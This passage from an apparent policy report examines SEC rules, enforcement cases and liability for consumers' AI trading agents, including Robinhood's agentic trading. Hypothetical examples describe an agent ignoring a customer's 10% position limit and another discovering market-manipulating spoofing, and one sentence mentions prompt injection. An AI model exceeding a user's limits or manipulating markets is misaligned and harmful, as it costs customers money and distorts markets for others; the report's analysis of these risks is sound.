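| Estimated cost for each firm | Simple technology | Complex technology |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and fixing conflicts, at the start | $11,150 | $156,100 |
| Finding and fixing conflicts, each year | $5,575 | $78,050 |
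| Written policies and records, each year | About $43,400 | About $43,400 |

A small adviser with simple tools would have spent nearly eight times as much each year on documentation as on addressing the conflicts themselves. If it had 500 clients, its total would come to about $98 per client per year, compared with about $1.20 for Plover, which has complex tools and 100,000 clients. The SEC acknowledged that some firms might give up even technologies without conflicts, because proving there were none would cost too much. A narrower rule, limited to software that ranks, recommends or promotes investments, would have kept most of the benefit.

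Robinhood's other main complaint was that the SEC had abandoned disclosure, "the bedrock of the federal securities laws", without compelling evidence that it fails. The law firm Dechert's *SEC Proposes New Regulatory Framework for Use of AI by Broker-Dealers* also describes a shift away from the traditional focus on disclosure.

The SEC replied that software deals with investors too often, and changes too quickly, for disclosure to keep up. A single notice for the whole relationship would be too vague, and a notice with every message would be too much to read. It also argued that prompts and game-like features work on people's psychology, so more information may not counteract them. Existing duties also require more than disclosure in some cases.

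These are sensible arguments, but the SEC's main example, Schwab's cash allocations, was weak. Schwab had misdescribed the reason for the allocations, so the case can't show what clients would have done with an accurate explanation. The experiments on disclosure support the SEC's doubts better, although they don't establish that disclosure makes automated advice worse.

### The withdrawal

The SEC never adopted the rule. On 12 June 2025 it announced that it was withdrawing this and 13 other proposals, and that any future action would start with a new proposal (SEC, *Conflicts of Interest Associated with the Use of Predictive Data Analytics*, 2025). The SEC did not say in the notice whether it agreed with the objections. Carlton Fields' *One Fell Swoop* describes the withdrawal as part of a wider effort to undo the previous administration's rulemaking. The SEC also withdrew a proposed best-execution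 rule at the same time, so its plans for order routing lapsed too.

In June 2026 seven members of the House of Representatives urged the SEC to revisit the issues in its 2023 proposal, because brokerages had begun letting customers connect AI agents to their accounts. Reviving that proposal would solve only part of the problem, because it covered technology that a broker-dealer or adviser used. It would have applied to an agent supplied by the broker, but probably not to one that the customer got from a technology company.

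### The rules in force

In the US, Regulation Best Interest requires brokers who make recommendations to meet four obligations, covering disclosure, care, conflicts of interest and compliance. It is strictest about the incentives of individual salespeople. Brokers must reduce the conflicts these create, and must abolish time-limited sales contests, quotas and bonuses tied to particular securities. For many firm-level conflicts, disclosure is enough if the recommendation itself meets the duty of care. Because an algorithm earns no bonus, a payment like Fund B's falls under this lighter rule for firms.

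The rule also applies only if the broker has made a recommendation. In a letter to state regulators, Robinhood (2023) says this depends on whether a message is a "call to action" and how closely the firm has tailored it to the customer. Research pages, stock screeners and news alerts that customers sign up for generally don't count, but Robinhood treats its algorithm's suggestions for a first trade as recommendations. A list of funds ranked partly by what they pay the broker might fall outside the rule if every customer saw the same list, whereas the 2023 proposal would have covered it.

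The UK combines a duty with a ban. Since the end of 2012, firms that recommend investments to retail customers have not been allowed to take commission from the companies whose products they recommend. They must agree a charge with the customer instead. The Consumer Duty also requires firms to act in good faith, avoid foreseeable harm and offer fair value. Customers can't sue a firm for breaching this duty, but they can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service.

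The EU bans some of these payments, which it calls inducements. Since 2018, independent advisers and portfolio managers have had to refuse them or pass them on to the client. Other advisers may keep them if the payments improve the service and don't conflict with the client's interest. In May 2023 the European Commission proposed extending the ban to sales without advice, but national governments removed the extension from their negotiating position in June 2024, according to IEU Monitoring (2024).

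Governments and the European Parliament reached a deal in December 2025 that keeps the payments legal under tighter conditions. National ambassadors approved the final text on 5 June 2026 (Roux, 2026, *EU retail investment deal approved by national ambassadors*). In *EU Retail Investment Strategy*, Linklaters expected formal adoption no earlier than the last quarter of 2026, and most of the changes to apply no earlier than about the second quarter of 2029. Separately, the EU has banned payment for order flow, and a transition period for some countries ended in June 2026.

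Plover's position therefore depends on where it operates and what service it provides:

| Where | Service | Can Plover keep Fund B's $40? |
|---|---|---|
| US | Investment adviser | Yes, with full disclosure and informed consent, if the advice still serves the client |
| US | Broker making a recommendation | Yes, with disclosure, if the recommendation is in the customer's best interest |
| US | Broker making no recommendation | Yes, subject to rules on fraud and fair dealing |
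| UK | Advice or portfolio management | No |
| EU | Independent advice or portfolio management | No |
| EU | Other advice, or sales without advice | Yes, under conditions |

Most robo-advisers manage portfolios, so the existing European ban already covers them. The long argument in Brussels mattered more to banks and trading apps.

### What happened after commission bans

The British ban changed what advisers sold. A review by the consultancy Europe Economics (2014) for the FCA found that product charges had fallen by at least as much as the old commissions, and that sales of products that used to pay high commissions had declined. But some customers still paid as much as before or more, because advisers now charged them directly.

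Advice became harder to get for people with modest savings. The number of advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, although the same reforms raised the qualifications that advisers needed, so the fall can't all be attributed to the ban. In 2016 the Financial Advice Market Review, run by the FCA and the Treasury, reported that the share of advice firms requiring a portfolio of more than £100,000 had risen from about 13% in 2013 to 32% in 2015. By then, roughly two-thirds of retail investment products were sold without advice, up from about 40% before the ban. The FCA's new "targeted support" is partly an attempt to fill this gap.

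Australia's experience is harder to interpret. The country banned most commissions on investment advice in 2013, and the number of advisers fell from about 28,000 in 2018 to under 16,000 in 2023. But a public inquiry into misconduct, new education requirements and the large banks' exit from the business all followed the ban, and may also have contributed to the fall.

Investors don't always do worse without an adviser. Chalmers and Reuter (2020), in *Is Conflicted Investment Advice Better than No Advice?*, studied an Oregon university retirement plan that stopped offering new members access to brokers. Members who would probably have used a broker instead chose target-date funds, which shift from shares to bonds as retirement approaches. The brokers' clients had taken similar risks but earned less, partly because broker fees averaged 0.90% a year. The result depends on the plan offering a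 good, simple alternative, which somebody choosing alone from thousands of funds doesn't have.

The access problem should also be smaller for automated advice. A human adviser who spends five hours a year on a customer at $150 an hour needs $750, or 3.75% of a $20,000 account, and few customers would pay that. If software costs Plover $30 per customer, a visible fee of 0.15% on the same account covers it. Plover would have a much weaker case than a human adviser for claiming it can't serve small customers without commissions.

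A ban on outside payments would still leave Plover free to profit from its own group's products. Schwab put clients' cash in its own bank, so no outside company had to pay Schwab for it. British regulators could challenge such a design under the Consumer Duty, but they would have to show case by case that the product was poor value, which a ban avoids.

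## Examining firms and penalising failures

Schwab's robo-adviser had been operating for seven years when the SEC announced its penalty. Supervisors need to find such problems sooner, but most of their sources of information are much more useful for detecting sudden trading failures than for detecting software that costs each customer a little every year.

### Trading records and surveillance

In 2012 the SEC told the exchanges and FINRA to build the consolidated audit trail, a single database of orders and trades in US shares and options. Berman had called for one after the flash crash. SEC staff can use it to follow an order from the broker that received it to the exchange that filled it. If a broker's algorithm started sending 600 orders a second for one client, they could see when it began and which broker was responsible. But the database doesn't include questionnaire answers or what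 an adviser earns, so staff can't tell from it whether an automated adviser has put a customer's house deposit into shares.

Surveillance systems search trading records for signs of manipulation. Regulators and exchanges run their own searches, but firms do much of the searching themselves. In its 2025 review of ten trading firms, the FCA found that many had built their own systems to suit their kind of trading. Some hadn't invested enough to keep up with the scale and complexity of their trading. Others had no formal procedure for investigating alerts, which often slowed investigations, and at some firms a few people handled a very large number of alerts.

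If three people handle 300 alerts in an eight-hour day, they have less than five minutes for each. That is enough to dismiss an obvious false alarm but not to reconstruct a series of orders on four exchanges. Some firms in the review investigated random samples of closed alerts again, which takes little work and can catch mistakes by overworked staff. If staff wrongly close 5% of alerts, rechecking 60 closed alerts has about a 95% chance of finding at least one mistake.

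Even a well-staffed team sees only the patterns somebody has defined as suspicious. Those patterns concern market abuse, so a robo-adviser that holds too much of its clients' money in cash won't trigger an alert.

### Self-assessments and attestations

A firm's annual self-assessment can include problems that never appear in trading data, but only if the firm knows about them and is willing to record them. Some of the ten firms had external auditors review their self-assessments. These reviews often led to recommendations, which the firms then tracked.

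The FCA asked two of the ten firms for attestations, according to its *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), a reply to a freedom of information request. An attestation is a formal statement, normally signed by a senior manager, that the firm has fixed a problem or will do so. It requires little work from the supervisor and makes it hard for the manager to claim ignorance later, but it is still the firm's own word unless somebody checks it. The FCA also said it had made no further data requests since finishing the review. It replied only about a month after publishing its findings, so this is weak evidence about how closely it followed up.

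### Examinations

An examiner can ask for documents that no database holds, such as internal forecasts or the formula behind a risk score. Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for October 2026* (2026) describes the examination process set out in the SEC's new handbook. A firm generally has two weeks to produce the first set of documents. SEC staff and the firm discuss possible problems at a closing meeting, and the firm typically has 30 days to answer a deficiency letter.

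The main weakness is that the SEC examines only a small share of investment advisers each year. Bureaucracy Times' *The SEC Published Its Priorities. The Budget Published the Odds* (2026), which draws on the SEC's budget request, reports that the agency examined between 14% and 16% of advisers each year from fiscal 2020 to 2024, and 13% in fiscal 2025. The SEC projected 9% for fiscal 2026 and 11% for fiscal 2027, or about 1,800 of more than 16,300 advisers. At the 2027 rate, an adviser would wait about nine years on average between examinations if the SEC chose firms at random. Because the SEC considers tips, news reports and a firm's history, a firm with a clean record and an unnoticed conflict of interest may wait longer.

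The SEC has also lost experienced people. GAO's *Recent Workforce Reductions and Other Personnel Management Changes* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, found that 14% of examination staff and 18% of enforcement staff left in fiscal 2025. GAO also interviewed 61 SEC employees, who weren't a representative sample, and 33 of them said that departing colleagues had unique knowledge or expertise.

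In *SEC Enforcement Trends for Investment Advisers* (2026), Morgan Lewis expects these cuts to lead to more off-site examinations. Working remotely, an examiner can still recompute risk scores, but will find it harder to watch how staff respond to an alert or to check whether a model builder can change an approved setting.

Examinations can also work before they start. AXA Rosenberg disclosed its coding error after it learned that SEC examiners were coming.

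### Complaints, whistleblowers and self-reporting

Customers readily report a frozen account or a missing withdrawal, but they rarely notice when an algorithm costs them slightly more than a fair one would, because they never see the fair result. The small losses at Betterment and Citadel were of this kind. AXA Rosenberg's clients did complain, but only about poor performance.

An employee may know why the firm chose a particular design, which the other sources usually don't show. The SEC pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions above $1 million. In fiscal 2026 it awarded more than $158 million to 65 people, an average of about $2.4 million, according to WilmerHale's *Numbers Tell a Story, Just Not This One* (2026). The threshold gives employees little reason to report smaller cases. Wealthfront's penalty was $250,000, so a tip about its wash sales would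 have earned nothing. Firms can also discourage reports. The whistleblower violation in Two Sigma's case was requiring departing employees to declare that they hadn't complained to any government agency.

WilmerHale found that settlements in fiscal 2026 gave firms meaningful credit for reporting themselves, cooperating and fixing the problem. This credit appeals most to a firm that expects someone else to find the fault soon. A firm profiting from a conflict of interest that nobody has noticed has much less reason to come forward.

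### False claims to use AI

In March 2024 the SEC settled with two advisers that had claimed to use AI in ways they didn't, a practice known as AI washing. According to the SEC (2024), Delphia, a firm in Toronto, claimed between 2019 and 2023 that it used clients' data and machine learning to choose investments, but it had no such capability. Global Predictions, in San Francisco, called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor", misrepresented its forecasts and advertised tax-loss harvesting that it didn't offer. Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

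Delphia's case also shows the risk of relying on examinations alone. According to the SEC's order, the firm admitted to examiners in 2021 that it had built no algorithm to use clients' data. It corrected some of its statements but kept making false ones until 2023.

Several later cases followed the same pattern:

- In October 2024 the SEC settled with Rimar Capital and two of its executives over claims that an AI platform traded automatically for clients. The executives paid $310,000 in penalties.
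- In January 2025 it settled with Presto Automation, which had claimed that its AI removed the need for people to take drive-through restaurant orders. People still had to help with the vast majority of them. The SEC imposed no fine.
- In April 2025 the SEC and federal prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app that had raised more than $40 million. He had told investors that its AI completed purchases on retailers' websites by itself. The authorities alleged that contract workers did so by hand.
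- In October 2026 the SEC sued two former executives of Linqto, a platform for buying into private companies. Morrison Foerster reports allegations that Linqto advertised prices that adjusted to demand while its staff set them manually, and that internal analyses showed almost all offerings priced above fair value.

Nate is the most relevant example for AI agents because it claimed to be one. A shopper who received the right shoes could not tell that a person had typed in the order.

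Some recent cases involve no working product. *Fake signals, frozen accounts* (Romero, 2026) describes an SEC suit over a fake crypto platform that allegedly took $12.5 million from more than 300 people using invented AI trading signals. *Fake WhatsApp-Fueled Trades Bilked Investors, SEC Says* (Claims Journal, 2026) put losses from fake AI trading schemes at more than $15 million, though the two figures may overlap. Supervising algorithms can do little about these schemes because there is no algorithm to examine.

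### Why a false claim is easier to prove

An investigator can prove that an advertising claim is false by comparing it with what the firm actually does. Suppose Plover, the invented robo-adviser, advertises that AI selects every client's funds. If the investigator asks for the model and its training records, and Plover can produce only a spreadsheet with five rules, the case is nearly proved. The SEC doesn't have to prove that any client lost money, and one of the main anti-fraud provisions for advisers covers careless misstatements as well as deliberate ones.

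A harmful design takes much more work to prove. If Plover's formula gives a small weight to its own revenue, the investigator has to find that weight, work out what the software would have recommended without it, and show that the alternative was better for clients. If Plover mentioned the conflict in its disclosures, the investigator also has to argue about whether the wording was clear enough.

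Firms can therefore avoid the easiest charge by deleting a sentence from their website, without changing the software. Enforcement against AI washing is useful because it makes advertising more honest, but it gives firms little reason to improve their advice.

### Delays and payments

The table lists the main cases by the time between the end of the conduct and the first order. It gives the firm's gain or, where the regulator didn't publish that, the loss to customers or to the firm itself.

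| Case | Conduct ended | Order | Delay | Gain or loss | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AXA Rosenberg | April 2010 | February 2011 | 10 months | Clients lost $217 million | $242 million |
| Knight Capital | August 2012 | October 2013 | 14 months | Firm lost $460 million | $12 million |
| Delphia | 2023 | March 2024 | Under 15 months | Not published | $225,000 |
| Two Sigma | August 2023 | January 2025 | 17 months | Clients lost $165 million | $255 million, including repayments |
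| Robinhood | June 2019 | December 2020 | 18 months | Customers lost $34.1 million | $65 million |
| Citigroup | May 2022 | May 2024 | 2 years | Firm lost $48 million | £61.6 million |
| Aegon and Transamerica | 2015 | August 2018 | About 3 years | Firms gained $53.3 million | $97.6 million |
| Betterment | 2019 | April 2023 | Over 3 years | Clients lost $4 million | $9 million |
| Schwab | November 2018 | June 2022 | 3 years 7 months | Firm gained $46 million | $187 million |
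| BlueCrest | End of 2015 | December 2020 | 5 years | Firm gained $108 million | $170 million |
| Citadel Securities | January 2010 | January 2017 | 7 years | Firm gained $5.2 million | $22.6 million |

The four cases about conflicts of interest (Robinhood, Schwab, BlueCrest and Citadel) took more than four years on average, compared with 14 months for Knight and two years for Citigroup. Eleven cases are too few to prove much, but a plausible reason for the difference is that everyone in the market could see Knight's and Citigroup's failures within minutes, whereas the conflicts looked like normal business. BlueCrest's investors outside the US waited even longer, until October 2025, for the FCA to secure their $101 million.

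US law generally gives the SEC five years from a violation to seek a penalty, unless the firm agrees to more time. A firm that hides a conflict of interest for longer than that may never pay a penalty for the early years.

### Did Schwab's misconduct pay?

A simple calculation shows how likely detection must be for a penalty to deter a firm that cares only about money:

expected profit = gain − (chance of being caught × payment)

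By 2018 Schwab had made almost $46 million from clients' cash, according to Seward & Kissel. It later paid about $187 million, which included giving back that gain. With a 10% chance of being caught, the expected payment would have been $18.7 million and the expected profit $27.3 million. With a 50% chance, Schwab would have expected to lose $47.5 million. The misconduct would have been profitable on average if the chance of being caught was below about 25% (46/187).

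The threshold for Citadel was similar, at 23%, but for BlueCrest's SEC settlement it was 63%. Morrison Foerster reports that in an October 2026 case, Snowden Capital, an adviser with about $8.9 billion under management, had failed to properly disclose what an affiliated broker earned from clients' loans and cash. Snowden paid about $364,590 in all, including $226,317 in gains it gave up. With a penalty of that size, breaking the rule is profitable unless the chance of being caught is above 62%, which is close to BlueCrest's threshold.

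Whether the chance of being caught reaches 25% depends partly on how often examiners visit. Suppose a firm runs a hidden conflict for four years and an examiner who visits has an even chance of finding it. If the SEC examines 15% of advisers at random each year, it has a 27% chance of catching the firm. At 11%, the chance falls to 20%, so the cut in examinations alone would be enough to make the misconduct profitable. (A firm as large as Schwab can expect more frequent visits than this.)

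The calculation leaves out several things, and some of them matter a lot:

- **Honest profit.** Schwab could have disclosed its reasons and kept many of the same clients. If half of the $46 million would have come in anyway, the lie earned only $23 million and the threshold falls to about 12%.
- **Delay.** Schwab had the money years before it paid. If it could earn 8% a year elsewhere and paid five years after the gain, the payment was worth only about $127 million to it at the time, and the threshold rises to 36%.
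- **Legal costs.** Another $20 million for lawyers would lower the threshold to 22%.
- **Reputation.** If Schwab lost future business worth as much as its $135 million penalty, the threshold would fall to 14%.
- **Who pays.** A manager may collect a bonus for this year's revenue, while shareholders pay the penalty after the manager has left.

The last point may be the most important, because none of the four orders about conflicts of interest charged an individual. By comparison, two-thirds of the SEC's standalone actions in fiscal 2026 named at least one person (SEC, 2026).

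### Whether enforcement changes behaviour

Much of a penalty's deterrent effect seems to come from damage to the firm's reputation. Armour, Mayer and Polo (2017), in *Regulatory Sanctions and Reputational Damage in Financial Markets*, studied share prices after the London Stock Exchange and the FCA's predecessor announced penalties. Firms whose misconduct had harmed customers or investors lost nearly nine times the fine in market value, on top of the fine itself, but there was no such loss when the misconduct had harmed third parties. Nine times Schwab's penalty would be $1.2 billion, but the ratio probably doesn't hold for penalties as large as Schwab's. The absence of a loss when third parties were harmed also implies that reputation won't deter a firm from disrupting the market for others, so fines and limits matter more in such cases.

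Examinations also appear to help. In 2012 US law moved many medium-sized advisers from SEC to state supervision, and state regulators often had fewer resources. Charoenwong, Kwan and Umar (2019), in *Does Regulatory Jurisdiction Affect the Quality of Investment-Adviser Regulation?*, found that complaints against these advisers then rose by 30% to 40% of their usual rate, compared with advisers who stayed with the SEC. The increase was larger in states whose regulators had fewer resources. This is good evidence that weaker supervision leads to worse conduct, at least among human advisers, though complaints would not capture harm that clients couldn't see.

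The cases suggest that enforcement changes what firms say more readily than what they do. Schwab and Robinhood changed their public statements but kept the arrangements behind them. Citigroup's case is more discouraging because the trader's error in 2022 came after four years of warnings from the PRA.

The SEC filed 348 enforcement actions in fiscal 2026, down 40% from 583 in fiscal 2024, according to WilmerHale. Civil penalties in fiscal 2026 totalled $343 million, so Schwab's alone would have made up 39% of the total. The SEC's leaders argue that such counts are a poor measure of success, which is fair because one huge case can distort a year's total. But a firm deciding whether to risk a violation will probably notice that the SEC is bringing fewer cases.

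### The cases nobody publishes

A case becomes public only if someone detects the problem and the regulator can prove it and decides to act. Suppose 40 firms make false claims about AI and 60 run software with a harmful conflict of interest. If the regulator detects and proves half of the false claims but only 5% of the conflicts, it publishes 20 cases about false claims and three about conflicts. A reader relying on those cases would think false claims made up 87% of the problems, when they made up 40%.

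Estimates of undetected misconduct are rare. *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?* (Dyck, Morse and Zingales, 2024) estimates that only about a third of corporate frauds come to light in normal times. It bases this on the unusually close scrutiny that former clients of the accounting firm Arthur Andersen faced after its collapse. That detection rate would be enough to deter a firm facing Schwab's ratio of gain to payment, but not one facing Snowden's. The estimate covers large public companies watched by auditors and journalists, and a small weight in a robo-adviser's formula is probably harder to find than fraud at such a company.

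Published cases are also slow to appear. The order against Schwab came seven years and three months after it launched its robo-adviser. At that pace, a conflict of interest hidden in an AI agent launched in January 2026 would not lead to an order until April 2033.

### What SEC examiners look for now

Examiners can partly correct for this bias by looking for problems that nobody has reported. The SEC's (2026) priorities for fiscal 2027, published on 23 October, include advisers' fiduciary duty and conflicts of interest, and emerging technologies such as "super intelligence", the government's new name for AI. Almazora (2026), in *SEC’s 2027 exam priorities put RIA conflicts and cyber risks in focus*, reports that the work on conflicts covers fee rebates, fee calculations and cash management. An examiner following that list could well ask why a robo-adviser holds so much cash.

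The priorities on AI have become less helpful to customers of automated advice. For fiscal 2026, examiners planned to check firms' claims about automated tools, AI and trading algorithms, according to the law firm Dorsey (2025). Hunter (2026) explains in *Six Takeaways From the SEC's 2027 Exam Priorities* that the 2027 list puts more weight on protecting firms from AI-enabled attacks, such as a fake voicemail from the chief executive asking for an urgent payment. The list isn't exhaustive, so examiners can still test automated advice, but with fewer examinations they will probably do so less often.

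SEC examiners are also reportedly asking how advisers train and supervise employees who use AI. InvestmentNews' *SEC examination requests reveal a focus on technology and training* (2026) notes that the SEC hasn't announced any fines over this. The concern is largely that staff may expose clients' data by building their own tools, which is a separate issue from the quality of the tools' advice.

The SEC also plans to use AI in its own examinations. Such a tool could check the portfolios of 200,000 clients against a firm's formula within minutes. But it would have found nothing wrong at Schwab if the accounts held the amount of cash the firm had set. The evidence there was in internal models and revenue targets, which software can search quickly only if an examiner thinks to ask for them.

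## Deciding who answers for a consumer's AI agent

Schwab designed its robo-adviser, ran it and profited from it, so the SEC had little trouble deciding whom to charge. A trade by a consumer's AI agent can involve four parties, each of which can blame another if the trade goes wrong: the customer who sets the goal, the broker that holds the account, the company that provides the agent, and the developer of the agent's underlying AI model.

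### What customers can already buy

On 27 May 2026 Robinhood began letting customers connect outside AI agents to a brokerage account and a credit card. According to Robinhood (2026), agents connect through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets them use other companies' services. The agent can trade only with the money in a separate account that the customer opens for it. The customer gets a notification of every trade and can disconnect the agent with one tap.

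The separate account restricts what an agent can trade but not what it can read. Lawyers at Husch Blackwell report on LexBlog that a connected agent can see all the customer's accounts, including account numbers, balances and past orders. A faulty agent that only buys shares can't lose more than the customer put into its account, but a leak could expose the customer's whole financial position at the broker.

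Customers choose whether an agent needs their approval for each trade. Robinhood's *Trading with your agent* warns that an agent can trade without confirmation if the customer has told it not to ask. Approvals are on by default, according to the comparison site Finder. Finder also reports that agents can now trade options and cryptocurrency as well as shares.

For purchases, the agent gets a virtual credit card with its own number and a spending limit that only the customer can change. The customer can require approval of every purchase. Robinhood suggests telling an agent to buy a new pair of sneakers as soon as the price drops below $300.

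The agents come from other companies. Entrepreneur's *Robinhood Will Now Let AI Trade Your Stocks* names Anthropic's Claude and the coding agent Cursor, and Robinhood's *Agentic Trading overview* gives instructions for several others, including Grok. Any AI platform that supports the protocol can connect. Robinhood says that it "does not control, supervise, monitor, recommend, or audit these AI agents", and that customers assume all risk for the orders they place. Its product page, *Put institutional power to work*, still carried the same terms in August.

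Robinhood customers had opened more than 70,000 agent accounts by early July, according to The Information, equal to about 0.25% of the broker's 27.7 million customers. A Robinhood executive told the publication that some people used them mainly for research or to set different agents against each other. Finder later put the figure at about 200,000 customers and $1.6 billion of trades, or about $8,000 per customer. That is small for a broker of this size, but fast growth for a product that is only months old.

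Rival products give the customer different kinds of control. The details below come from Miczulski's *Is Agentic Trading Safe?*, published by Finder, which earns money from some of the firms it covers.

| Product | Launch in 2026 | Main control |
|---|---|---|
| Public's Agents | 31 March | Customer approves each agent before it goes live |
| Robinhood's Agentic Trading | 27 May | Separate account, optional approval of each trade |
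| Coinbase for Agents | 11 June | Customer's limits on trade size and spending |
| SoFi's Composer | Late June | Customer sets the rules and can test them on past data |

### One bad trade

Suppose Dana, the invented client saving for a house, puts $5,000 into an agent's account. She tells the agent to buy shares in American companies and to keep no more than 10% of the money in any one company. The agent mistakes a two-year-old story about a small company's new drug for current news and spends $4,500 on the company's shares. The next day the shares fall by 40% and Dana loses $1,800. She would have lost $200 on that company if the agent had kept to her limit, so exceeding it cost her about $1,600. Who owes her that money, if anyone, depends on how she got the agent.

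#### The broker's own agent

If the broker built both the agent and its model, Dana has only one firm to deal with. If the agent proposes the trade and she approves it, the proposal looks like a recommendation, so Regulation Best Interest should apply. If the agent trades without asking, the broker has discretion over her account. A US broker with continuing discretion generally has to register as an investment adviser, and it then owes the customer a fiduciary duty.

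The broker must also supervise the agent. FINRA's *GenAI*, a chapter of its 2026 oversight report, cites Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system tailored to the firm's business. If the agent ignored a plain 10% limit, that would be strong evidence that the supervisory system was inadequate.

The broker has a stronger case if Dana wrote the trading rule herself. If she had told the agent to buy whichever share rose most on good news, the broker could argue that it only carried out her decision. Products such as Composer are closer to this arrangement. Robinhood appears to be preparing its own agent, since it has a user agreement for one that asks testers to report errors through internal channels.

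#### An agent the customer connects

When Dana connects an outside agent, the broker must still seek the best available terms for her order and run the order through its pre-trade controls. Her $4,500 order passes them easily. The market access rule protects the market and the broker's finances, but it doesn't stop a customer from putting 90% of an account into one small company. Regulation Best Interest probably doesn't apply, because the broker hasn't recommended the shares.

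The agent's provider is the more natural candidate for an adviser's duties, because its product chose the shares. But LexBlog notes that it is unsettled whether an autonomous system legally gives "investment advice" and, if so, whether the adviser is the developer, the platform or the firm that licenses the tool. The provider could say that it sells a general assistant for a monthly fee and isn't in the business of advising on securities. It might also cite *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), in which the Supreme Court held that newsletters with impersonal advice fell outside the Investment Advisers Act. That comparison seems weak, because the agent picked shares for Dana's own account and bought them with her money.

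Dana may have no contract with the model's developer. Anthropic supplies both Claude and the model behind it, but Cursor can run on other companies' models. She could still try a claim against such a developer under negligence, product liability or consumer protection law, but she would have to show that the model was at fault, rather than Cursor's design or her own instruction.

She would probably also have to bring separate cases against the broker and the AI company. US brokers' contracts usually require disputes to go to FINRA arbitration, and AI companies don't have to take part because they aren't FINRA members. Few people would bring two cases over $1,600.

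#### A broker's agent on another company's model

If the broker offers an agent under its own name but rents the model from a developer, Dana's position is much the same as with an agent the broker built. The broker keeps its duties when it outsources the work, much as ESMA holds a firm responsible for a supplier's trading algorithm. The developer's obligations are mainly to the broker, under their contract.

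That contract may leave the broker with most of the losses. Suppose the developer updates its model and the new version makes the mistake from Dana's case in 20,000 accounts, losing $1,600 in each, or $32 million in total. If the contract limits the developer's liability to a year's fees of $2 million, the broker must cover the other $30 million. The broker therefore has good reason to insist on notice of every update and to test the new version before customers use it.

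The table sets out the position in US law.

| Party | Broker's own agent | Agent the customer connects | Broker's agent, rented model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | Bears ordinary market losses | Also accepts the agent's errors, by contract | Bears ordinary market losses |
| Broker | Best execution, pre-trade controls and supervision; best-interest or fiduciary duty if it recommends or manages | Best execution and pre-trade controls; best-interest duty doubtful | Same as for its own agent |
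| Agent provider | Is the broker | May be an investment adviser; unsettled | Is the broker |
| Model developer | Is the broker | General law on negligence and consumer protection; unsettled | Contract with the broker |

### What the customer's agreement can settle

Dana accepted all risk when she opened the account, but US securities law voids any contract term that waives a broker's duties under that law. If Robinhood owes her such a duty, its disclaimer can't remove it. The terms can still help Robinhood argue that the duty never arose, because they support its claim about who made the decision.

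According to LexBlog, the clause on risk suggests that the customer is responsible even for the agent's civil, regulatory or criminal violations. But a private contract can't decide who has committed a crime, and the law is poorly prepared for that question. Spoofing, for example, means placing an order with the intent to cancel it before anyone trades with it. Suppose Dana's agent, told only to "make money", discovers that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them moves the price in its favour. Dana didn't intend this, the provider didn't know about it, and courts have no settled way of attributing intent to software.

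The CFTC has consistently held firms responsible for their trading algorithms. In December 2024, its staff reminded regulated firms that existing rules apply to AI but, as LexBlog points out, didn't explain how to apply the rules that depend on intent. Some manipulation rules also cover reckless conduct, so they could apply to a provider that had seen its agent manipulate a market before and left it running.

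Card purchases raise a similar problem. US law limits a cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50, but it doesn't count a purchase as unauthorised if the buyer had the cardholder's authority. Suppose Dana tells her agent to spend at most $300 on sneakers, and it pays $450 with a card that has a $600 limit. The bank that issued the card can argue that Dana gave the agent the card, while Dana can argue that she authorised only a purchase of up to $300. The card's spending limit is much better protection than either argument, because the bank can enforce it without knowing what she told the agent.

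### What American regulators have said

In May 2026, before Robinhood's launch, SEC chairman Atkins stated a general principle in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility*: firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy" and must tell investors how they use those tools. He also said that the SEC wouldn't dictate which models firms use, and that he was giving his own views, not the agency's.

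This principle covers an agent that the broker supplies, even if the broker rents the model. It is much less clear whether the principle covers an agent that the customer connects. Robinhood deployed the connection, an AI company offered the agent, and Dana connected the two.

On 23 June, House Democrats sent the SEC 13 questions about this gap. In the letter, published by the Office of Rep. Bill Foster (2026), they ask whether any of a broker's duties change when a customer chooses an outside agent, and when an agent or its developer would have to register as a broker or adviser. They also ask whether the SEC approved these products before they launched, and whether it requires approvals, logs, a dispute process, or limits on funding and order size.

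The members also asked whether the SEC had assessed the risk of agents acting on invented or outdated information, or of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in text that an agent reads. Another question was whether agents trained on similar data might all make the same trades at once.

The members asked for answers by 31 July. *Why Is the SEC So Silent About Agentic Trading?*, a personal blog post (elmerdata.ai, 2026), found no public reply by 13 August, and none appears to have followed. This is weak evidence about the SEC's views because, as the post notes, agencies often answer letters from the minority party late or not at all, and the SEC may have replied to the members privately.

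The SEC's roundtable on 9 November was about machine-understandable data, meaning information in a form that software can process reliably. Alois (2026) reported beforehand in *SEC And AI* that it would also cover "super intelligence". Commissioner Uyeda opened the event and Chairman Atkins closed it (Newsroom America, *SEC Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data Closes With Remarks From Chairman Atkins*, 2026). Neither the agency's announcement nor the reports mention a decision on customers' agents. Bulusu (2026) reported the next day, in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards*, that Atkins had said the technology depends on the integrity of its inputs. Better company data might help Dana's agent date a drug approval correctly, but it wouldn't determine who pays if the agent gets it wrong.

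FINRA has been more specific, though only about agents that brokers use in their own business. Its 2026 list of risks includes agents that act without human approval, lack the knowledge a specialised task requires, or mishandle sensitive data. FINRA also warns that a decision with many steps can be hard to trace. It suggests that firms consider monitoring what an agent can access, recording its actions, restricting its behaviour and deciding where a person must step in. Ruppert wrote in January that his observations on agents created no new requirements.

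FINRA's next report, published on 7 December, goes further. It suggests giving agents narrow access to a firm's systems, keeping detailed activity logs, and making clear who has authority to shut an agent down, according to Almazora (2026), in *FINRA oversight report puts AI agents, private credit under scrutiny*. It also suggests keeping agents out of systems for trading, payments or changes to accounts. Brokers are now selling customers access to trading and payments for their agents, which FINRA suggests brokers deny to their own. The two positions can be consistent, because a customer's agent risks $5,000 in a separate account, while a broker's agent might reach every client's money. But a broker that considers an agent too risky for its own systems should be ready to explain why its customers can manage the same risk.

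### What other regulators have said

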